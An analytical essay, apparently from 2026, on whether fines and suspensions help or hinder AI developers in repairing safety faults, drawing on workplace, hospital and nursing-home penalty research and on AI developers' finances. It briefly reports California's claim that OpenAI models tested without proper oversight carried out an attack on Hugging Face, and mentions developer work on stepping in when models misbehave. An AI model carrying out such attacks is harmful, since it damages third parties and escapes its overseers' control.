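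The mills had few violations to reduce, since only a little over 2% of them were in violation in an average month. They also measured their own pollution, so some of the improvement could be dishonest reporting. The researchers checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present and found no sign that they did. Employees also risked prison if they falsified reports.

Publicity can extend a penalty's effect to other workplaces. OSHA began issuing press releases about penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 to $45,000, depending on the region. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to estimate the effect of publicity. Violations fell by 73% at other companies within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to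 improve compliance as much as one press release did. The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity gave organised workers more leverage over their employers. Publicity about an AI developer might have a similar effect if its engineers could credibly threaten to leave.

OSHA uses the cutoff to pick out the worst offenders, so most of these fines are presumably smaller. The average firm in Levine's California sample had 34 employees and, by his figures, an annual payroll of roughly $2.3 million. Even a $40,000 fine would have been less than 2% of that. The workplace studies therefore show that modest penalties can improve safety without noticeable damage to firms, but not what happens when a fine takes a large share of the money a firm needs for repairs.

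The general possibility of punishment seems to achieve less than a visible case of it. In the Institute for Work & Health's review, the chance of an inspection was less effective than an inspection that led to a penalty. Lessons may not spread even within a company. Schubert and colleagues cite research in which inspections at one site did not necessarily improve safety at the company's other sites. The few frontier developers probably watch each other more closely than most manufacturers do, and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 after the government acted against Anthropic may be an example. But with so few companies, a penalty also deters fewer others, so weakening one company matters more.

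### Protection while the fault remains

A suspension can protect people even if it doesn't encourage a repair. Becker argued similarly that switching from fines to imprisonment should reduce offences, at least for a time, because offenders can't commit them while locked up.

If a faulty model caused ten serious injuries a day and its developer needed 30 days to fix it, leaving it on sale during the repair would lead to 300 injuries. A suspension would prevent all of them, even if it doubled the repair time to 60 days because engineers had no fresh data from users. The slower repair would matter much more if the regulator had to lift the suspension after a fixed period, or if a court overturned it, because the model could then return to the market unrepaired.

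Becker's analysis of punishment also shows the drawback of this protection. Society loses very little from a fine beyond the expense of collecting it, since the public receives what the offender pays. Most other punishments hurt people besides the offender. A suspension takes a product away from everyone who used it safely, for 60 days in the example. Most people would accept that loss to prevent 300 serious injuries, but not to prevent a few mildly annoying answers.

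A suspension may also push some users towards a competitor's model with worse faults, which would cancel part of the protection.

### Detection, concealment and contested cases

These arguments for deterrence all assume that the regulator has a reasonable chance of finding the fault. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models AI companies and the regulators who oversee them, suggests that a regulator with a low detection rate needs stronger punishments. In one version of the model, companies' behaviour came closest to what society wanted when regulators detected about 60% of unsafe conduct. Real regulators will probably detect less. But when regulators had very strong incentives, welfare fell because they punished companies that society would have preferred them to leave alone.

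A company can also reduce its chance of being caught. Suppose the developer facing the $20 million repair could instead spend $14 million hiding the fault, which would cut the chance of a fine from 25% to 5%. With a $40 million fine, concealment would cost $16 million on average, compared with $10 million for doing nothing. With an $80 million fine, concealment would cost $18 million on average, while repairing the fault or doing nothing would each cost $20 million. Doubling the fine would therefore make concealment the cheapest choice. To make the repair cheapest, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $120 million or punish concealment separately.

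American factories provide some evidence that companies hide safety problems and that fines can make them stop. In the late 1980s OSHA imposed fines of several million dollars on a few large manufacturing plants for keeping poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large plants then more than doubled, according to Levine. The plants had presumably been leaving many injuries out of their records. An AI regulator could likewise punish a missing incident report more heavily than the incident, so that staff have less to fear from recording a fault.

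Companies may also move the risk elsewhere. Schubert and colleagues describe research which found that firms that had broken safety rules in one US state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. An AI developer could similarly delay a risky feature in a country with strict rules and release it in other countries. It could also contest the fine. A developer that expects its lawyers to halve the chance of paying will treat an $80 million fine much like a $40 million one, and in the example it would skip the repair.

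Deterrence weakens further when the possible harm is more than a company could pay for. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, in which the leading company might deploy an unsafe system to stay ahead. The leader would have to put up collateral worth twice the economic loss from a global catastrophe to remove that temptation completely, and no company is likely to be able to afford that. Smaller liabilities still make deployment safer in the model, and the improvement grows with the amount a regulator can make the leader pay, but a leader facing a large liability might still decide that deployment was worth the risk.

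## Whether AI developers lack the money to fix failures after a fine

People who think sanctions make safety failures harder to fix usually have in mind a firm that wants to fix its model but can't afford to after paying a fine, while supporters of sanctions picture one that has the money but would rather not make the repair. AI developers' finances largely determine which description fits them.

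### Willingness and means

A firm is willing to repair a fault if leaving it alone would cost more. This is the earlier condition, *C* < *p* × *F* + *L*, where *F* now stands for a further fine for leaving the fault in place. The firm also needs the means, which it has if

*M* − *D* ≥ *C* + *R*

Here *M* is the cash the firm holds or can raise in time, *D* is the fine it already owes and *C* is again the cost of the repair. *R* is the firm's loss on its ordinary business during the repair (running costs minus income).

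A hypothetical start-up has $12 million in cash and a fault that will take four months and $6 million to fix. It spends $1.5 million a month and earns $1 million, so it will lose $2 million over the four months. If it ignores the fault, it faces a 25% chance of an $8 million fine and expects to lose $7 million in other ways. Doing nothing therefore costs $9 million on average, more than the $6 million repair, so the start-up wants to fix the fault. It can also afford the repair, because the repair and the running loss together come to $8 million.

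Suppose the regulator has already fined the start-up $8 million. The start-up has $4 million left, half of what it needs for the repair. Any fine above $4 million would stop the repair unless an investor or a bank provided the rest of the money. The fine may also weaken the start-up's motive to make the repair, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem, because a firm with $4 million can't lose $9 million by ignoring a fault.

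A rich developer, by contrast, may have enough money for a repair but save money by not making it. Suppose it holds $50 billion, owes a $500 million fine and faces a $200 million repair. Its business will lose $2 billion during the repair period whether or not it fixes the fault. After paying the fine, it has $49.5 billion to cover costs of $2.2 billion. But if ignoring the fault would cause $50 million in other losses and carry a 25% chance of another $500 million fine, doing nothing would cost an average of $175 million, $25 million less than the repair. The regulator would have to threaten a fine of more than $600 million to make the repair the less expensive choice. Lowering fines for everyone would therefore let the start-up pay for its repair but leave the rich developer even less likely to fix its fault.

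Paying the same fine in instalments can leave the start-up enough money for the repair. If it pays $2 million now and $2 million at the end of each of the next three years, it has $10 million for the $8 million it needs, and it finishes the repair with $2 million left. Over the following eight months it loses another $4 million, and then the second instalment falls due, which leaves it $4 million short after a year. It would have run out of cash by then even without a fine, so it had to raise money anyway. Instalments let it do so after fixing its model, when raising money should be easier.

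A suspension also uses up cash, because the developer loses income. If the regulator takes the start-up's only product off the market for the four months of the repair, instead of fining it, the running loss over those months rises from $2 million to $6 million, and the start-up needs all of its $12 million. If the lack of user data stretches the work to a fifth month, it needs $13.5 million and runs out of cash before it finishes. It would save a little on servers, but not on the engineers it needs for the repair.

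A suspension mainly changes the first test for the rich developer. If it earns $5 billion a month, it loses more from two days off the market than the whole repair costs.

### The largest fines the law allows

American laws on frontier AI set low maximum fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish its safety framework, follow it or report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A proposed successor, RAISE Act 2.0, would apply the same maximums to each day a violation lasts, so a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days, according to PYMNTS.

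The EU's AI Act caps fines at 3% of the previous year's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring an information request as well as for breaking the safety rules, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

These maximums look small beside the revenue of the two best-known developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $184 million a day. OpenAI's was about $10 billion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*), or $109 million a day. The table shows how long each company would take to bring in the amount of each fine at those rates. The EU row assumes 2026 revenue of $50 billion for Anthropic, based on a fourth quarter equal to the third,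 and $36 billion for OpenAI, which the company reportedly expects.

| Law | Maximum fine | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act (New York), repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), repeat violation lasting 30 days | $90 million | 12 hours | 20 hours |
| AI Act (EU) | 3% of annual turnover | 8 days | 10 days |

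A small firm's exposure to fines depends on where it operates. The fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. RAISE Act 2.0 would add any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, which would include well-funded laboratories that sell very little. The start-up with $12 million would fall below all of these thresholds.

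The AI Act applies to small firms, but its protection against large fines has a gap. Under Article 99, which covers AI systems, a small company's fine cannot exceed a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower. The start-up in the example earns $12 million a year, so a 3% limit would be $360,000, which it could pay and still fund the repair. But Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, had no such rule when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. If the start-up had trained its own general-purpose model, the limit would be €15 million, more than all its cash. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it probably wouldn't fine the start-up that much, but even a fine well below the limit could leave it unable to afford the repair.

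### Revenue, cash and promises to spend

Revenue is a poor guide to how much money a developer can spare. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter despite revenue of $17 billion. The company's amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme.

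Anthropic's cash is a better guide to whether it could pay for fixes after a fine. At the end of September it had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Its stock market listing in November raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Even before the listing, the EU's maximum fine based on its 2026 turnover, roughly $1.5 billion, would have taken just over 1% of its cash and short-term investments. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of the year. That is about $5.5 million a day, enough to cover the highest daily fine in RAISE Act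 2.0.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was a paper loss that does not reduce the money available for a repair. It came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which became more expensive because the company's value had risen.

The main strain on Anthropic's finances is the spending it has committed to. CNN Chile reports that the company has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and about $448 billion by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch point out that Anthropic must pay for any computing contract it can't cancel, even if it doesn't use the capacity. They add that many of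 its customers can leave at any time and that five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* notes that at the end of June only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic. It also warns that Anthropic could struggle to pay for its computing if growth slows much further. Anthropic might well cut safety work in that case, and a fine would make things slightly worse. But $1.5 billion is small compared with contracts that cost over $100 billion a year, and the EU's limit on fines would fall along with turnover.

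OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its 2025 net loss was about $38.5 billion, according to audited accounts reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Much of that was again an accounting adjustment, but the operating loss was still $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. OpenAI submitted its own draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, so outsiders rely on leaked accounts and reports of investor briefings, and don't know how much cash it holds.

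SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites a projection that OpenAI will spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. That shortfall averages about $153 million a day, and a daily fine of $3 million would increase it by about 2%. A company that spends this much more than it takes in has the money to fix failures after a fine only while investors keep funding it. Investors supplied OpenAI with $122 billion in March 2026.

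A sanction could therefore hurt OpenAI far more by frightening investors than by taking its cash. So far, investors have shown little sign of being frightened. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI. That month, Bloomberg reported that the company was completing a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic's shares rose 34% on their first day of trading, five months after the government forced two of its models offline. Investors might react differently to a large court judgment, or to a suspension of a developer's main product that looked likely to last.

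OpenAI already cannot afford to do everything it wants. Jacobs reports that the company shut down its Sora video model and narrowed its work to core products. It also spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, five times as much as the year before. The largest EU fine on that year's turnover would have been about $390 million, or 7% of the sales and marketing budget. OpenAI could have paid it by cutting marketing instead of safety work, though nothing would have required managers to do so.

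### What developers have actually had to pay

Regulators have fined AI developers mainly under privacy law, and the fines have been modest. In 2023 South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, over a data leak. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis and for telling people too little about this use of their data. A court in Rome annulled that fine in March 2026.

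The Italian fine was about 0.4% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2024, so it could hardly have left the company unable to pay for a repair. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times what the company earned in Italy during the period in question. A developer that compares a fine with its income from one country may decide to leave that country instead of fixing the fault, even if it can afford the repair. In 2025 the Italian authority also fined Luka, the much smaller company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Luka's case would better show whether a fine can use up the money for a repair, but the company doesn't publish its accounts.

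The largest known payment by a frontier developer is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay to settle the Bartz case, brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* gives the company's revenue for that year as $4.59 billion, so the settlement was about a third of revenue and nearly 11 times the maximum fine under the EU's 3% limit. Anthropic plainly still had the money to fix safety failures. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. It could also pay in instalments, and investors were eager to put money in, so a developer with slower growth might have suffered more. The accounts don't show whether Anthropic's safety teams got less than they would have otherwise.

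California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, could cost the company far more than any fine so far, or very little; reports of the suit mention no sum. California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also said the attack was one of 80 known incidents, CBS News reported.

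It is unclear what profits a court could make OpenAI give up, since the company loses more than $10 billion a quarter and could argue that it made none. The Unfair Competition Law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of a million Californian customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. For ten million customers, it would be $25 billion, more than OpenAI's combined revenue for the second and third quarters. In 2022, an appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a case over pelvic mesh implants, counting individual marketing materials and communications as violations.

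The law requires judges to consider a defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth when they set the penalty, so OpenAI could raise its ability to pay in court. But after the attack, the company promised to spend "significantly more" on its ability to step in when its models misbehave, the Los Angeles Times reported. It made the promise before California sued, so the suit can't have caused it, although the company may have expected legal trouble.

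### Evidence from firms that ran short of cash

Evidence from other industries gives good reason to think that safety suffers when companies are short of money. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from American workplaces with the accounts of the listed companies that owned them. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt. They also rose after a company's cash flow fell unexpectedly, and dropped after it rose unexpectedly. The changes in cash flow are the more convincing evidence, because bad management might cause both heavy debt and frequent injuries.

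Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value fell substantially as its injury rate rose. This suggests that at least some of these companies were willing to spend more on safety, because they would have gained from it, but lacked the cash.

Airlines show a similar pattern. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, particularly at the smaller carriers. An airline that is losing money may put off maintenance or keep older aircraft in service, and a small carrier has fewer other sources of money. Bad management could also explain part of the link, since it can cause both losses and accidents.

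Neither study covered fines, which take cash away as a bad year does but also give managers a reason to spend on safety, so the studies support only half of the case against sanctions. Their findings apply best to AI start-ups and to developers with heavy debts. Anthropic's formal debt was only $6.2 billion in September, all of it in convertible notes held by Amazon. But its computing contracts resemble debt in that the payments fall due in bad years as well as good ones. Such contracts are the most likely reason a frontier developer would come to behave like the indebted companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's data.

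### Staff and computing power

Rich developers can still run short of other resources, such as computing power. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic listed the inability to secure enough of it among the major risks to its business. The company was still able to rent $5.0 billion worth at short notice in the third quarter, but it said this cost significantly more than computing bought under long contracts.

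CNN Chile reports that Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. A repair therefore uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers or train the next model. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so using 2% of that capacity for a month to retrain a faulty model would cost roughly $66 million. The company can easily afford this, but managers still have to decide that the repair is worth more than the chips' other uses.

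In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI the year before. If Leike's account is right, OpenAI had the means to support the team but gave other work priority, and a fine would have been more likely to help the team than to hurt it.

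Skilled staff are harder to get than chips. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, which is 100 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. A developer that can match such offers can pay a fine and still afford to keep its best researchers.

It is therefore more useful to ask how much a rich developer will give up for safety than how much money it has. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's first prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger from AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks the company will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. On the day of the listing, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its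 systems were safe. Companies write prospectuses cautiously because investors can sue over misleading ones, and a public promise is easy to make, so an expensive delay would be better evidence of what Anthropic will give up for safety than either statement.

### Whether AI makes repairs cheaper

Both tests include the cost of a repair, so reducing that cost makes a firm more willing and more able to repair a fault. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI will do much of the work that safety rules require. They list jobs that AI agents could plausibly take over, including attacking a model to find its weaknesses, running safety tests, watching for incidents and writing reports to regulators. Several of these jobs are also stages of a repair. Some developers already use AI to search for flaws in their models.

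Suppose testing, monitoring and reporting make up $2.5 million of the start-up's $6 million repair, and AI does them for $500,000. The repair then costs $4 million, and the largest fine the start-up can survive rises from $4 million to $6 million. It still couldn't survive an $8 million fine paid at once. The rich developer needs a much smaller percentage saving, because its repair costs $200 million and doing nothing costs $175 million. Cutting the repair cost by just over an eighth would make the repair worthwhile without a larger fine.

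O'Keefe and Frazier expect some of these costs to remain. Agents that work only on computers can't guard a data centre, and some methods of training a model to behave well still need a lot of human judgement. To protect small firms in the meantime, they propose that some AI rules take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. A regulator considering a fine could similarly ask what a repair would cost a small firm that used the available tools.

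Automated testing also uses computing power, which the largest developers already find scarce. A model used to test a repaired model may share its fault if the two were trained in much the same way, so people still have to check some of the results. AI also cannot remove the cost of retraining, a late launch or a trial with real users.

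## Hospitals and nursing homes after financial penalties

Many American hospitals and nursing homes have little money to spare, so if financial penalties hinder safety repairs, the effect should be easier to see there than at the richest AI developers. Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, cuts its payments to hospitals that score badly on safety or readmissions. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, also fines nursing homes that break care standards.

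### How the hospital safety penalty works

Hospital-acquired conditions are injuries and infections that patients get during treatment, such as pressure sores or bloodstream infections from catheters. Since October 2014, under its Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, CMS has ranked hospitals on these conditions every year and held back 1% of Medicare payments from the worst quarter. As Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues explain in *Measurement matters* (2021), the ranking score combines a composite measure of complications, which CMS takes from billing records, with infection rates that hospitals report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The infection rates made up 65% of the score in the first year and 85% by the third.

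Suppose a hospital has revenue of $500 million a year, including $150 million from Medicare. If it falls in the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals, it loses $1.5 million, whether it narrowly missed the cutoff or had the worst score in the country. It can also improve its care and still be penalised, because a quarter of hospitals are ranked worst every year.

Suppose this hospital could cut its chance of a penalty from 60% to 20% by spending $1 million on infection control. It would save $600,000 in penalties on average, so the work would need to bring at least $400,000 in other benefits, such as shorter stays, to pay for itself. The penalty is therefore a fairly weak reason to act. It is also only 0.3% of the hospital's revenue, so it would rarely determine whether the hospital could afford the work.

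### Acquired conditions after the penalty

The cutoff lets researchers use a regression discontinuity design, which compares hospitals just above a penalty threshold with those just below it. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so the penalty probably explains any later difference between them. Sankaran and colleagues used this design in a 2019 *BMJ* study of 3,238 hospitals, 708 of which were penalised in the programme's first year. The study covered about 15.5 million Medicare discharges between July 2014 and November 2016.

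| Outcome | Average at penalised hospitals | Estimated effect of the penalty | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired conditions per 1,000 episodes of care | 2.72 | −0.16 | −0.53 to +0.20 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 14.4% | −0.36 points | −1.06 to +0.33 |
| Death within 30 days | 9.0% | −0.04 points | −0.59 to +0.52 |

None of these effects was statistically significant, and no type of hospital showed a clear improvement. *Changes in hospital safety following penalties* (AHRQ PSNet, 2019), a US health research agency's summary of the study, concludes that this casts doubt on whether financial penalties make patients safer. But the range for acquired conditions runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 7%, so the researchers could have missed a worthwhile improvement. They are less likely to have missed a large deterioration, which counts against the idea that a penalty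 of this size severely damages a hospital's safety work.

The estimates apply to hospitals near the cutoff. The worst hospitals might have reacted differently, particularly if they were also the poorest. The design also can't detect an effect of the threat of a penalty. A hospital that narrowly escaped a penalty one year could easily receive one the next, so it had almost as much reason to improve as a hospital that had just paid. If the threat had made all hospitals safer, the two groups would still have looked alike.

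Sheetz and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by comparing clinical records from before and after the programme began. The records covered 2010 to 2018 and came from a large group of Michigan hospitals that work together on surgical quality. Hospital-acquired conditions fell by about 8%, from 133.4 to 122.2 per 1,000 discharges. But complications that the programme didn't count fell by more, so the penalty was probably not the reason. Because these hospitals were already cooperating on safety, a penalty may have had less effect on them than on other hospitals.

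Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, used national data to compare infections after colon surgery and hysterectomy with infections after other operations, and found no significant effect of the program. The data stop in September 2015, just before the first penalties that counted surgical infections, so Gai could have detected only changes hospitals made before those penalties.

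Hospitals may have had trouble knowing what to do. Sheetz pointed out that the steps that prevent falls may have nothing to do with those that prevent catheter infections, so a hospital needs a separate strategy for each condition. This "may not be feasible or even practical for many hospitals", he said in the Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes*. If he is right, many hospitals lacked the capacity to make these improvements before the penalties. The penalties would not have given them that capacity, but would not have been the main reason they lacked it.

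AHRQ PSNet contrasts the penalties with Partnership for Patients, a federal scheme in which hospitals shared methods for preventing harm, and credits such collaborations with marked reductions in hospital-acquired conditions. But Peter Pronovost and Ashish Jha, two prominent patient-safety researchers, argued in 2014 that the scheme's evaluation was too weak to show that it had caused the improvement. The scheme also overlapped with the penalty programme, which makes the two harder to compare.

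### Why careful hospitals can score worse

A penalty can encourage safer care only if safer hospitals get better scores. This can fail with blood clots after surgery, because some cause no obvious symptoms and a hospital finds them only if it scans for them. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, found that hospitals with higher quality scores gave more patients treatment to prevent clots and yet recorded worse clot rates. Hospitals that scanned more patients found more clots, an effect researchers call surveillance bias or detection bias.

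Two hypothetical hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients. The first is good at prevention, so only 15 of its patients develop clots, and it scans widely and finds 12 of them. The second has 20 patients with clots but scans only those with clear symptoms and finds 8. The first hospital's recorded clot rate is 50% higher, even though fewer of its patients have clots and it leaves only 3 of them undiagnosed, compared with 12 at the second.

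Some critics doubted the original finding because it came from billing data. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between Hospital Imaging Use and Venous Thromboembolism Events Rates*, therefore repeated the test with clinical records from 208 hospitals and found the same pattern. Clots after surgery made up about a quarter of the billing-based composite in the penalty programme's first two years, so a hospital could improve its score by ordering fewer scans as well as by preventing clots.

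Detection bias may partly explain which hospitals pay. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues cite research in which penalised hospitals had more quality accreditations than others and did better on other measures of care. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* reviews a study of 3,284 hospitals by Rajaram and colleagues, in which the odds of a penalty were 2.6 times as high at the hospitals with the most teaching as at those with none. CMS has since revised its methods, but Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues (2024) found in *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* that some of the imbalance remained, with major teaching hospitals that also serve many poor patients still twice as likely to pay as hospitals that do neither. These hospitals also treat sicker people, and the scores may not fully adjust for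 that, so better detection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The formula has also changed from year to year. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues scored a single set of results from 1,704 hospitals with the formulas for 2015 to 2018. The 2015 and 2016 formulas penalised nearly the same hospitals, but the 2016 and 2017 formulas overlapped on only 40% of them. Just 15% of the penalised hospitals would have paid under all four. Most of the difference came from changes to the composite. For instance, accidental cuts during surgery accounted for 38% of the composite in 2017 and less than 1% in 2018.

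Many hospitals in the sample had no infection data, so their scores depended entirely on the composite, and the programme as a whole may be steadier than these figures suggest. But CMS generally announced the changes after the assessment period had ended. A hospital could therefore spend money on the complications that had counted most and still be penalised because the weights had changed. The researchers worry that some safe hospitals will then divert money from other improvements, while less safe ones avoid the penalty and do too little. This would waste a hospital's capacity to fix problems even if it could easily afford the penalty.

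### The readmissions penalty

Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which began in October 2012, penalises hospitals when more patients than expected are readmitted within 30 days. It first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The penalty grows with the number of excess readmissions, up to 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments, so a hospital that improves can reduce its penalty even if it stays worse than average.

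Ziedan (2017) estimated the programme's effect using the way its penalty is calculated. A hospital with no excess readmissions pays nothing, and above that point the penalty rises steadily. If the penalty changes behaviour, the trend in hospitals' later results should change slope at the same point, called a kink. Ziedan estimated that hospitals penalised for heart-attack readmissions reduced them by 30% and spent 40% more on heart-attack patients. At least for this condition, the hospitals evidently found money for better care despite the penalty.

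Evidence on the programme as a whole is more mixed. Readmissions fell nationally after it began, but part of the fall may not be real. New standards for electronic claims let hospitals record more diagnoses, which made their patients look sicker and so lowered their risk-adjusted readmission rates. Some hospitals would have recovered from a bad period anyway, as workplaces do after a bad year for injuries.

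A spiral of repeated penalties is most likely at safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor patients. These patients may lack a regular doctor or someone at home to help them recover. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* reports that a larger share of safety-net hospitals than of other hospitals paid penalties in every year from 2013 to 2016. Yet their readmission rates for all three conditions fell at least as much as those of other hospitals. Some of this improvement may again be the usual recovery after a bad period, but it would be unlikely if the penalties had seriously weakened these hospitals.

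These hospitals kept paying penalties because they started from a worse position and CMS compared them with all other hospitals. Since October 2018, CMS has compared hospitals with others that have a similar share of poor patients. A regulator that looked only at the repeated penalties before that change might have wrongly concluded that the hospitals were not improving.

Other patients could still get worse care, because a hospital that spends 40% more on heart attacks may take nurses or beds from people whose readmissions do not count towards a penalty. However, the Michigan study of acquired conditions found the opposite pattern, with larger improvements in the complications that CMS ignored. A more serious worry is that the readmissions programme harmed patients it did cover. Wadhera and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2018 that deaths in the month after discharge rose among patients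 with heart failure or pneumonia once the programme began. Hospitals may have become too reluctant to readmit people, although researchers still dispute whether the programme caused the rise.

Researchers also disagree about how much the penalties hurt hospitals' finances. The 2017 *Health Affairs* study pointed to a possible spiral, but Bazzoli and colleagues (2018) found that an increase in the penalty had no significant effect on safety-net hospitals' total margins, the share of income a hospital keeps after its costs. These hospitals had higher penalties than others, but they seemed to make up the loss with income from sources other than patient care, which may not always be available.

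However, a hospital can keep a stable margin and still lose some of its ability to fix safety problems. If it loses $1 million and lays off ten nurses to save $1 million, its margin stays the same. Bazzoli and colleagues' finding makes a financial collapse unlikely, but the 2017 study's claim that some hospitals invested less could still be true.

### Fines on nursing homes

CMS imposed 8,402 fines on nursing homes in 2023, about three-quarters of its enforcement actions against them that year. Schumacher studied 3,745 fined homes for the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research centre in New York, and found that more than half owed fines of less than 0.25% of their annual patient revenue.

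Most violations lead to no fine. Inspectors recorded 419,400 violations over three years and rated 5.7% as having harmed residents or put them in immediate danger, according to NursingHome411 (2026), a group that campaigns for residents. The group adds that homes very rarely face a penalty for less serious violations. Schumacher cites a case study of a California chain that had tens of millions of dollars in revenue and paid a few thousand dollars in fines while violations continued for years.

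Schumacher found little research on whether nursing-home fines improve care. Fines follow bad performance, so fined homes will look worse than others whether or not the fines help. Staff shortages or a poor manager can lead to both fines and further violations. CMS often combines a fine with compulsory training or a stop on payments, so researchers can't tell which measure worked.

In February 2026 CMS fined Parham Healthcare and Rehabilitation Center in Virginia $114,300 after inspectors found 11 victims of abuse, most of whom other residents had attacked. It added $520 for each day the home stayed out of compliance, and threatened to stop paying for new residents after 17 March. Inspectors found another two dangerous violations before they cleared the home, according to WTVR's *Henrico nursing home facing $114K fine, cited with more 'immediate jeopardy' violations* (2026). Since April 2025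 they had cited the home four times for the same serious failing. The fine didn't prevent the home from passing its latest inspection, but the threat to its income from new residents, or the repeated visits, may have done more than the fine to bring about the repairs.

Homes may also struggle to work out what regulators want. *Nursing home administrator experiences navigating changing regulatory environment* reports 156 interviews with administrators of 40 homes between July 2020 and December 2021, during the pandemic. The administrators described rules that changed often and state and federal guidance that sometimes conflicted. Some may have been making excuses, but a home can't be sure what to fix if two regulators disagree about what counts as a fault.

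### What a fine does to a home's finances

The evidence on the financial effects of fines is better. Schumacher (2026), in *The effect of civil money penalties on the financial performance*, followed 12,219 nursing homes from 2012 to 2019 and compared each home's results in years with and without fines. He measured the fines in days of operating costs and allowed for changes in occupancy, staffing and the local economy. The average home made a profit of only 20 cents on every $100 of income, so even a small loss could matter.

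| Size of fine | Median fine | Change in profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one day's costs | $7,962 | −0.86 points |
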